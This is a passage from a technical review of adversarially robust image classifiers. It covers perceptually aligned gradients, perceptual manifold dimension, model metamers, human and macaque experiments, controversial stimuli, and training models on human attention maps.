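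Robust networks don't need this help, which is good evidence that training changed the features themselves. But a visualisation shows only what drives a feature to an extreme value. At the values that occur in ordinary photographs, the same feature might respond mostly to something else.

### Gradients that people can read

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels as a picture, only rescaling and clipping the values. The pictures looked like noise for standard networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones.

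They then followed the gradient much further than in training, moving Restricted ImageNet images by an l2 distance of up to 40 instead of 1. Images altered using robust networks often looked to people like members of another class, whereas those made with standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory. Later researchers named this property of robust networks "perceptually aligned gradients".

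Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question and trained for such gradients directly, without attacking any images. Their objective is

L(θ, x, y) + λ · sum over classes c of [ 1 − cos( ∇f_c(x), g(x, c) ) ]

where f_c is the model's score for class c, and g(x, c) is a direction in which x should come to look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points exactly along g.

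The researchers had to choose g themselves. The simplest option pointed from x towards an arbitrary training image of class c. A more principled one used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise and can estimate which changes make an image more typical of a class. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, evaluated with AutoAttack.

| Training | Unaltered images | l2 attack, 0.5 | l-infinity attack, 8/255 |
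|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training for aligned gradients therefore produces real robustness, though usually less than adversarial training does on this network. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-based method did much better than l2 adversarial training. It reached 74.79% accuracy on unaltered images and 65.96% under l2 attack, compared with 54.99% and 46.04% for adversarial training.

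The method in the second row, adding a faint copy of one arbitrary aeroplane, provided most of the l2 robustness, even though it is a crude way to make a picture look more like an aeroplane. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the gradients any consistent, image-like direction, whether or not it matches human perception. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye, but they did find that a larger λ gave both more recognisable changes and more robustness.

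A gradient picture can also change when the classifier's predictions do not. Class probabilities depend only on differences between the scores, so adding the same function h(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇h(x) to each score's gradient. Someone could use this to make an unreliable classifier's score gradients look meaningful. This manipulation does not affect gradients of the probabilities or the loss, which Tsipras and colleagues used.

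### Why robust gradients look like photographs

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and photographs occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible combinations. A small step along this surface leads to another plausible photograph, while a step away from it adds something no photograph would contain.

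Suppose that tiny random noise u, equally strong in every direction, changes the input. The output f then changes by about ∇f·u, so its average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The share of this change that comes from noise pointing off the surface is

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient at right angles to the surface. The same fraction measures how far the gradient departs from the surface. For very small noise, a model is therefore more robust off the surface than along it exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the surface. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 4 off it, the share is 16/25, or 64%. Reducing the second part to 1 lowers the share to 10%.

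Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it is not obvious why it should reduce the off-surface part in particular. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a model needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity off the surface does not help it fit the training photographs, so training can remove that part without reducing accuracy. They support the argument with experiments and a simple linear case, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for neural networks.

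Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. Stronger robust training first made ResNet-18 networks less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. As training strengthened further, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. At an intermediate strength, the networks' gradients looked most like a diffusion model's estimate of how to make the image more typical of its class. A designer who wants recognisable features should therefore not simply maximise robustness. The failures of overly invariant digit classifiers are consistent with this conclusion.

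The limits of two measuring tools weaken this evidence. The estimate of the surface came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. Such networks tend to lose faint detail, so some patterns counted as "off the surface" may occur in photographs and predict their class. The scores for resemblance between gradients came from LPIPS, which was built to compare photographs rather than gradients.

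A gradient along the surface can still highlight the wrong part of a picture. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, which carries information about the label, from distractors such as an irrelevant background. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies entirely in the signal. When they added a meaningless letter "A" to handwritten digits, noise on the letter affected a robust network relatively less than it affected a standard one. But a background that predicts the label, such as grass behind cows, counts as signal, so a readable gradient could highlight it and still fit the theory.

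### Following a video through the network

Another check produces a number instead of a picture. Earlier experiments suggest that human vision represents natural video along a straighter path than the raw pixels do. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) tested networks for the same property in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*. They computed the representation xₜ of each frame and the difference vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ between neighbouring frames, then measured the average angle between successive differences, which is zero for a perfectly straight path.

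Every adversarially trained image classifier tested represented video along a straighter path than its standard counterpart did, and most of these paths were straighter than the path of the pixels. A robust ResNet-50 also gave steadier probabilities for the correct label from frame to frame. Networks built to withstand blur, noise or small shifts did not straighten video like this, and the benefit of adversarial training did not extend to networks for outlining objects or predicting the next frame.

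Straightness takes little computation to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's impression of an image, but it is weak evidence of which features a network uses. For example, a representation that recorded only average brightness would follow a perfectly straight path through a steadily brightening video.

### Explaining another model with a robust network

Researchers also use robust features to explain models that lack them. A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. Finding one usually means minimising

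d(x₀, x) + λ · L(f(x), y′)

where d is a distance from the original image x₀ and y′ is the new answer. An adversarial example minimises the same kind of objective, so with a poor choice of d the "explanation" can be an invisible change.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, take the distance from the layers of a robust ResNet-50. Their method works on the compressed codes of an image generator, so that each step produces a realistic picture:

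1. Encode the original image and any example of the target class, and place a series of codes between them.
2. Adjust the codes in between so that the robust network's activations change as little as possible from one picture to the next. The result approximates a geodesic, the shortest path under that distance.
3. Release the far end and add the classification loss, with a weight that grows over time.
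4. At intervals, shorten the path by moving its end to the closest picture that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

For an ordinary cat-or-dog classifier, the path might lead from a photograph of a cat to a similar-looking dog. On animal pictures, the final images changed the classifier's answer 95% of the time. Their average LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.24, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. The gap was much wider when distance was measured with a different robust network (0.31 against 1.75), and narrow when it was measured with an ordinary network (0.53 against 0.65). The second robust network may give the method lower distances because it had the same kind of training as the one that guided the search. Zaher and colleagues collected no new data from people.

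The method also has the weakness of a regulariser, because the generator and the robust network steer the search away from invisible patterns, which the classifier under study may rely on. The final picture shows a visible change that would alter the classifier's answer, but it may leave out what produced the original answer.

### How many directions a class covers

The earlier checks examine images one at a time. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli instead studied the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For class c, this set contains every image x, with D pixel values between 0 and 1, for which

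p(c | x) > 0.9

They call this region the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from an image of random noise, repeatedly changed the pixel values to raise the probability of class c, kept every value between 0 and 1, and stopped when the probability passed 0.9. They used up to a million samples.

A small enough change to any image in the region leaves it inside, so strictly speaking the region extends in every direction. The researchers therefore measured how many directions it extends in substantially. They calculated the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions and combined them into the participation ratio:

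(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with nine times as much variance in one as in the other, the ratio is about 1.2.

| Set of images | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Confidently accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
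| Confidently accepted by a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Confidently accepted by a standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

A second measure of dimension, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently accepts exponentially many images that people would not.

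They propose that this also explains adversarial examples. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every possible image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. In their simplified model, the region is an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions of image space. The remaining dimensions contribute an average of (D − d)/6 to the squared distance between the region and a random image. For CIFAR-10, that is about 510 when d is 10 but only 2 when d is 3,060.

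The researchers tested this account on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, and the search had to move further to reach them, whether it started from random noise or from photographs. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

Samples from most regions looked like noise. In one network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across the classes, and no sample was recognisable. In another with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples were recognisable for horse, dog and deer, which had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Among the networks shown, recognisable samples came only from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust ones.

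### What the correlation can establish

The 18 networks show that region size is not fixed by the number of pixels and tends to shrink as robustness rises. This does not establish that shrinking the region causes robustness, because the networks also differ in architecture, training method and amount of data, and robust training could produce both the smaller regions and the robustness. None of the 18 was trained specifically to have smaller regions, so a direct test would train networks that way and then measure their robust accuracy.

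The sampling method partly builds in the correlation between participation ratio and robust accuracy. Random noise varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a slight change to the noise, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which replace more of the noise. The ratio therefore depends on how easily an attack succeeds when it starts from noise, which makes the correlation less surprising.

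Standard networks often give the correct class a probability of at least 0.95 on test photographs, but robust ones typically give it 0.6 to 0.7. With the threshold fixed at 0.9, the region for a robust network therefore leaves out many ordinary photographs that the network classifies correctly, and a lower threshold might give a larger dimension. The search also failed for two combinations of network and class, and the researchers left out networks whose gradients would have made sampling require much more computation.

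The comparison with people is rough as well. The figure of about 10 applies only to the photographs in a dataset. People also recognise drawings, recoloured pictures and photographs covered in noise, so the set of images they would confidently call a dog must be broader than the set of dog photographs. It would still exclude the pure noise that standard networks classify as dogs, so the basic finding of a mismatch holds.

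A smaller region need not be more human either. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in each region with those in photographs. Robust training had removed many directions, but even in the most robust networks, the main ones that remained matched those in photographs only slightly better than chance.

### When the picture looks right

A picture that looks right to an experimenter is weak evidence that a model classifies as people do. Raw pixels would pass the inversion test perfectly, because they determine exactly how an image looks, but a classifier that works directly on them could still base its answer on a faint texture. Inversion shows what information a representation contains, but not how much each part affects the classification, which depends on the final layer.

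The experimenter is also a poor judge of the result. Someone who knows that the target was a dog will find a dog in a blurred shape more easily than someone who doesn't, and a few striking examples can hide many failures. Recognisable gradients and reconstructions are common among robust networks, yet the robust models that Reznik and colleagues tested still agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. Showing model-generated images to people who don't know the target is a much harder test.

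## Testing the trained model against people and brains

Researchers have generated images from robust and ordinary networks and asked people to label them without knowing what each image is meant to show. They have also shown such images to monkeys while recording from their visual cortex. Robust networks usually match people and monkeys more closely than ordinary networks do, but a clear gap remains.

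### Model metamers

A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural one, even if the two look or sound very different. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by representation inversion, matching one layer at a time. They started from random noise and added no penalty for unnatural results. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's far better than those of two randomly chosen training examples matched each other.

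About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories. If a network discards only information that people also ignore when they name an object, people should give the metamer the same name as the original. With ten ordinary image networks, people's accuracy fell from layer to layer and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Training without labels did not solve the problem, and neither did training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result when people had to pick the spoken word from a list of 793.

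Adversarial training made metamers from all five robust image networks in the main comparison easier for people to recognise. Training on random changes of the same size did not, so the gain depends on searching for damaging changes. Feather and colleagues also added a smoothness penalty when they generated metamers from an ordinary network. This helped people recognise the metamers, but less than adversarial training did.

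In speech networks, training against attacks on the raw sound wave made the metamers easier to recognise in four of five cases. Training against attacks on the cochleagram, which represents sound roughly as the inner ear passes it on, helped more. This is modest evidence for defining the perturbation set on a representation closer to human perception.

People still recognised late-layer metamers from every robustly trained network tested less often than natural images and sounds. The 16-way choice also overstates how recognisable the image networks' metamers are, because people can often guess the category of a badly distorted picture.

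More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one far more often. That version had added filters that remove fine detail before each reduction in resolution.

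Robust accuracy measures whether a network keeps its label when an image changes in ways people don't notice, while the metamer test measures whether people still give an image the same label when it changes in ways that leave the network's activations the same. So a network can have high robust accuracy and still fail the metamer test, as overly invariant digit classifiers do.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

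Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Both people and the other networks usually failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of image networks, the more often other networks recognised a layer's metamers, the more often people did. Much of the difference between a network and people therefore seems specific to that network, rather than a result of the task or the data.

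Metamers from robust networks transferred better to other networks. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these peculiarities, consistent with the 2019 proposal. People may have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can run the same search on a human brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such peculiarities, since changes to training and architecture reduced them so much.

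### How the images are made

Nanda and colleagues gave people an easier task and got much higher scores for robust networks. People chose between the target photograph and random noise, and also matched each generated image to one of three photographs, where guessing would score about 33%. A harder version used three similar photographs. Three people completed each survey of 100 images. The table shows the results for ImageNet networks.

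| Network | Chose target over noise | Matched to the right photograph | Matched, similar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 87.8% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Robust VGG16 | 95.5% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 33.3% | not tested |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 38.4% | not tested |
| Ordinary VGG16 | 0.0% | 34.0% | not tested |

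People can match an image to one of three photographs from a trace of the right colours or outline, but to name its category they need to see a recognisable object. This probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Feather and colleagues.

The scores also depend on any penalty or reward added to the search. Under LPIPS, which is stricter than human judgement, a penalty on unnatural images raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 0% to 16%, while a reward for looking unlike the target lowered a robust ResNet-50's score from 51% to 14%. Part of that drop is expected, because the search maximised an LPIPS distance and LPIPS was also used for scoring.

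The benefit did not require labels. Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without class labels, teaching it to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. When the alterations included adversarial changes as well as crops and colour shifts, the network scored higher than the best robust classifier in the early and middle stages of training.

### Changing what people see

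If a robust network relies on features people use, changes to a picture that alter the network's answer should also alter people's answers. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the viewer then chose one of the nine animal groups in Restricted ImageNet.

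The researchers changed each picture by an l2 distance of up to 30, ten times the limit used to train their main robust network. A distance of 30 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20/255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising a picture.

Changes made to images using the robust network led people to give a different answer from the original label about 90% of the time. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending the image with a photograph from the target category, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no measurable effect.

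The effect extended beyond the kind of picture used in training. Searches that started from internet and social media photographs led people to the target category 55% of the time. Searches that started from random noise did so 70% of the time, although many of those images were unconvincing. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

The strength of the prior also affected the results. A network trained with an l2 limit of 3 was more effective at changing people's answers than one trained with a limit of 1, but a limit of 10 brought no further gain. Networks trained against l-infinity changes were significantly less effective than those trained against l2 changes.

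In these experiments, Gaziv and colleagues needed changes about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network, trained from different starting weights. This network was therefore still more sensitive than people, even to changes that people do notice.

The result is also a reason not to choose ε by testing people on random changes. A designer who did so and set the l2 limit at 30 would train the network to ignore changes that make most viewers see a dog as a bird.

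### Steering neurons in the visual cortex

Brain recordings from monkeys test a network's features more directly than people's answers do, because a person can give the same answer as the network for a different reason. Researchers usually record from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to raise the activity of chosen sites in IT while leaving the others alone. They worked with three macaques over two-day sessions:

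1. On the first day, they showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs and recorded the responses of about ten sites.
2. Overnight, they fitted a weighted sum of a robust ResNet-50's activations to each site's responses.
3. They then used this model to search for small changes to new photographs that should push the responses in a chosen direction.
4. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs and compared the responses.

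Let r be the change in the responses of n sites, and u the intended direction, scaled to length 1. The intended effect is r·u, and the side effect is

‖r − (r·u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

Suppose the aim is to raise only the first of ten sites. If that site rises by 3 and each of the others by 1, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is 1.

The researchers measured responses in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs. A site's full normal range is about 4σ. In tests with directions that combined several sites, the intended effect averaged 2.7σ and was about two and a half times the side effect. One site that normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second averaged 514 on the altered pictures. The model predicted larger intended effects and smaller side effects than the researchers measured.

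The altered pictures looked nearly the same as the originals to the researchers. This casts doubt on the idea that sharing features with the brain makes a model's features recognisable. If neurons in IT respond strongly to changes that people hardly see, a network could match those neurons closely and still rely on patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. The researchers did not ask people or monkeys to report what they saw, so the size of this problem is unknown. The main experiments also used only a robust network, so they don't show whether an ordinary one would have worked as well.

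### Robust and ordinary networks compared on the same neurons

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from areas of IT that respond to faces in two macaques, and fitted models to the same sites using a robust and an ordinary ResNet-50. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

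The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, intended to move a site's response from below its original level to above it. For five sites in the first monkey, the average correlation between intended and measured responses was 0.855 with the robust network and 0.470 with the ordinary one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's images emphasised whole face contours, while the ordinary network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur.

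A larger stage of the project suggests that the result extends beyond ResNet-50 and face areas. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported recordings from five macaques in three visual areas, with models based on ten networks. Adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and the vision transformer consistently moved the responses as intended.

Ordinary networks are also unreliable when used to simulate brain responses. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports that small, invisible changes to an image greatly altered the responses predicted by most current models of the visual cortex, including models that predict responses to ordinary images well.

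### Why good predictions can hide the wrong features

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how two models can predict neurons equally well but differ so much in how well they steer them. A fitted model predicts a response as w·x, where x is an image's features and w their weights. If a feature hardly varies in natural images, the fit can give it a badly wrong weight with little effect on the predictions. But steering moves the image's features along w, so the wrong weight changes that feature by the wrong amount.

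For example, suppose a neuron responds only to a face contour, which has a variance of 1 across photographs. The model of the neuron also includes a faint texture with a variance of 0.0001. The correct weights on the contour and texture are 1 and 0, but the fitted weights are 1 and 3. The model's predictions still correlate with the true responses to photographs at more than 0.999. However, a step of length 1 along the fitted weights mostly changes the texture. The model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 3.2, but the response rises by only 0.3.

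The same model would correctly predict the effect of changing only the contour. This fits another finding by Wang and colleagues, that some networks that fail to steer neurons can still predict which images made with other networks will steer them. The networks that fail also tend to produce fine-grained changes. Robust training reduces sensitivity to many such changes, which would explain its advantage, though the theory is about the fitting step, not adversarial training.

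Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) found similar results for hearing in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*. They synthesised sounds for which a robust and an ordinary network predicted different responses, and measured activity in people's auditory cortex with functional MRI. The robust network's predictions were substantially better in every region tested. Natural sounds did not reveal this difference, because both networks predicted much the same responses to them.

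### No gain on ordinary pictures

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, June 2025) found that robust training did not make networks more similar to macaques. The study used neural recordings to test whether the same pictures are easy or hard for both networks and monkeys to classify. For each pair of classes, such as chairs and tables, the researchers found the direction in a network's representation that best separates the two. A picture's position along that direction measures how chair-like it is for the network. They did the same with the activity of each monkey's neurons, then correlated the network's positions with the monkey's for the pictures within each class.

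This correlation leaves out features that don't help tell the classes apart. Because it is calculated within each class, the score can't be high just because both the monkey and the network can separate chairs from tables. To correct for noise, the researchers divided the correlation by a measure of how consistent each set of positions is when calculated from separate halves of the neurons or network units.

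| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

The recordings are from IT and V4, an earlier visual area, in two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures of objects from eight classes. Robust training made the networks much more similar to one another but did not make them more similar to the monkey recordings.

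This comparison is less controlled than that of Prince and colleagues, who used the same architecture with and without robust training. The nine robust networks differed from the ordinary ones in other ways, and among the ordinary networks, higher ImageNet accuracy went with lower similarity to the monkeys. A small effect of robust training in either direction could therefore have gone unnoticed. The 0.57 is also a rough benchmark, because it is based on only two monkeys and 100 neurons from each.

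The two results are compatible, because Qian and colleagues used pictures that had not been altered to bring out differences between the networks. Prince and colleagues also found little difference on ordinary photographs, and Skrill and colleagues found none on natural sounds. The benefit of robust training appears when researchers change an input in the directions to which a network is most sensitive. Adversarial training targets those directions, but a benefit there is little evidence of whether the network weighs the visible features of an ordinary picture as a monkey does.

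### Pictures on which two networks disagree

A controversial stimulus is an input made so that two models classify it differently, so people's answers must disagree with at least one of them. Both models may misclassify an ordinary adversarial example, and its maker has to assume that the altered image keeps its original label. People label a controversial stimulus after it is made, so its maker doesn't have to assume a label.

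In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used this method on models that classify handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When they paired an adversarially trained model with one that had no robust training, people's classifications tended to agree with the robust model's. This comparison bears most directly on whether robust training makes classification more human. When both models were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images.

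An unrecognisable image is a poor test of where the line between two classes lies, since it belongs to neither. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, which kept the images object-like. They made each image as follows:

1. Choose two robust networks and a different target class for each, such as "lion" for one and "container ship" for the other.
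2. Have the generator turn 128 random numbers, plus two that set the mixture of the two classes, into an image.
3. Score the image by how confidently each network assigns it to its own target class.
4. Adjust the numbers towards those that gave the best scores, and repeat for up to 500 rounds of 22 images.

With p₁ and p₂ as the probabilities that the two networks give to their targets, the search minimises

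−log p₁ − log p₂

This sum is small only when both probabilities are high. It is 0.21 if each is 0.9, but 4.6 if one is 0.99 and the other 0.01. The researchers used eight classes and every pairing of four networks, and kept the three most controversial images for each combination, for a total of 1,008. Each of the 60 participants labelled 168 images and rated their confidence, so ten people judged each image.

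### The noise ceiling

People do not always agree on such images, so no model could match every answer. The noise ceiling estimates the best score a model could achieve. Reznik and colleagues predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine who saw the image, which gives a lower bound on the ceiling. Including the person's own answer in the majority gives an upper bound.

Suppose eight people out of ten see a lion and two see a ship. For each person, the most common answer among the other nine is "lion", which matches 80% of the ten answers. Two people picked at random agree only 64% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer could therefore match people better than they match one another.

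On the images that targeted a given network, the lower bound was between 85.0% and 86.8%, while the four networks scored about 50%. When people said they were certain, the majority answer from other people matched theirs about 93% of the time, but the networks still scored between 48.0% and 52.6%. The results were similar for images on which all ten people agreed.

The design forced the four scores to average about 50%, but individual scores could still be far from 50%. If one network had matched people at 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulation, replacing people's answers with answers drawn from one network's predictions and adding a realistic amount of disagreement. That network then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images targeting it. The real scores therefore show that none of the four networks came close to matching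 people's judgments on these images.

On a measure that takes confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed slight agreement, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The two transformers' scores were not clearly different from 0.

### Networks the images did not target

Each of the four networks did better on images made to separate the other three, matching people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. As with metamers, much of the mismatch that a search finds is specific to the network it targets.

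The 17 robust networks that were not used to make the images scored between 60.7% and 73.2%. Their average of 67.3% is a little over halfway between guessing and the rate at which participants agreed with one another. Pairs of these networks gave the same answer only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a single non-human way of classifying the images.

Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. A moderate relationship would be hard to detect in so few networks, all of them already strongly robust, with accuracies under AutoAttack from 38.8% to 61.4%. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that further gains on the RobustBench leaderboard will make a network agree with people more often. Feather and colleagues also found no clear relationship among robust networks.

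### Near photographs and far from them

Reznik and colleagues attribute the contrast with the favourable results to the fact that robust training directly guides the model only near its training images. It gives no direct guidance on where to put the boundary between "lion" and "container ship" among images that don't closely resemble either. The generated images are of this kind, and people still mostly agree on how to classify them.

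Distance alone does not explain the difference, because the changes that altered people's answers in 2023 also went far beyond the training limit. The tests also search for different things. Gaziv and colleagues followed the directions to which a robust network was most sensitive and found that people were sensitive to them too. This result requires only that the network and people share some features. A search for controversial stimuli looks for images on which the answer depends on the features they do not share. A network that used both a lion's mane and some robust cue that people ignore could therefore do well in Gaziv and colleagues' test and badly on controversial stimuli.

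The choice of norm may also contribute. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained against l-infinity changes, which proved less effective at altering what people see. Nobody has yet run the same test on networks trained against l2 changes or changes within a learned distance.

Reznik and colleagues compared robust networks only with people, not with ordinary networks, so their results do not rule out a gain from robust training. Testing ordinary networks on the same 1,008 images would not be a fair comparison, because the search selected those images for their effect on robust networks and might have put other robust networks at a disadvantage too. A fair comparison would need images made to separate a robust network from an ordinary one, as Golan and colleagues made for digits and small photographs. In their tests, robust models matched people better than ordinary models did, but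 models that also learn what each class looks like matched people better still.

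## Training directly on human judgments

Instead of deriving a prior from a rule about pixel changes, a designer can collect it from people. Participants mark the parts of a picture that matter, choose which pictures are alike, or name what they see. Training then adds a penalty for disagreeing with them:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · (disagreement with people)

The setting λ determines how much weight the human judgments get relative to ordinary accuracy. This approach can express preferences that no norm captures, such as treating a cow as more important than the grass around it. But people can judge only a tiny share of possible pictures, and a model may learn to match their answers while relying on different features from the ones people use.

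### Marking what a model should ignore

An expert can sometimes see that a cue is misleading even though it predicts the label. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, cite a hospital model that learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk. The data did show this pattern, because the patients with asthma had received better care, but using it to decide who needs treatment would be dangerous.

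Their method lets the expert mark such cues. For each input, a mask A has the value 1 for every number the model should ignore and 0 elsewhere. The added term is

λ · Σ over d of [ A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ over c of log p(c | x) ]²

where d runs over the input's values and c over the classes. The derivative measures how much a small change to value d would alter the model's log-probabilities, so the term penalises sensitivity in the marked places. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward sensitivity in the other places, because even a correct model can have small gradients there when an input is far from the boundary between classes. If the mask covers everything, the penalty discourages sensitivity everywhere, much as robust training with a pixel norm does.

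They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for digits without squares, so the network must have stopped relying on them.

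The method can work with few masks. In a toy problem with two equally valid rules, the network always learned the same one. Penalising that rule on about 5% of the training examples made it learn the other, and 0.2% was enough when every training batch included some examples with masks. Choosing λ is harder, because validation data usually contain the same misleading cue as the training data, so a model that relies on the cue still scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equally large.

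When nobody can supply a mask, the researchers train a series of models, each penalised for using the inputs that most affected the earlier models' predictions. An expert then picks the model that relies on the most sensible inputs. One repetition was enough to restore accuracy on the digits with squares, though some later models went back to using the squares.

These networks were small, and the researchers had planted the misleading cues themselves. Masks are also limited because they mark regions of an image rather than patterns. A mask can be used to train a model to ignore the grass behind a cow, a cue that robust training can make a model rely on more. But any sensible mask would leave the cow uncovered, so the model could still use a faint texture on the cow's hide.

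### Marking what matters

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used marks of the opposite kind. Their data came from ClickMe, an online game in which a person reveals parts of a picture until a neural network partner recognises the object. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures, showing how likely players were to click on each pixel. People mostly chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

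The researchers first compared these maps with the gradients of 84 existing networks. A score of 100% means a network agrees with people as well as two halves of the players agree with each other. The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. A ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet scored 22%, no better than a network with 63% accuracy. Using the average of all the human maps for every picture, which mostly highlights the centre, did at least as well as half of the networks.

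Their "neural harmonizer" then trains a network to match the maps. Its added term is

λ · Σ over i of ‖ [z(P_i(g))]⁺ − [z(P_i(h))]⁺ ‖₂

where g is the network's gradient map, h is the human map, and P_i blurs and shrinks a map to scale i. The function z gives each map an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so only the pattern counts and not the size of the gradients. The plus sign keeps only the places of above-average importance. Pictures without a human map contribute only the ordinary loss.

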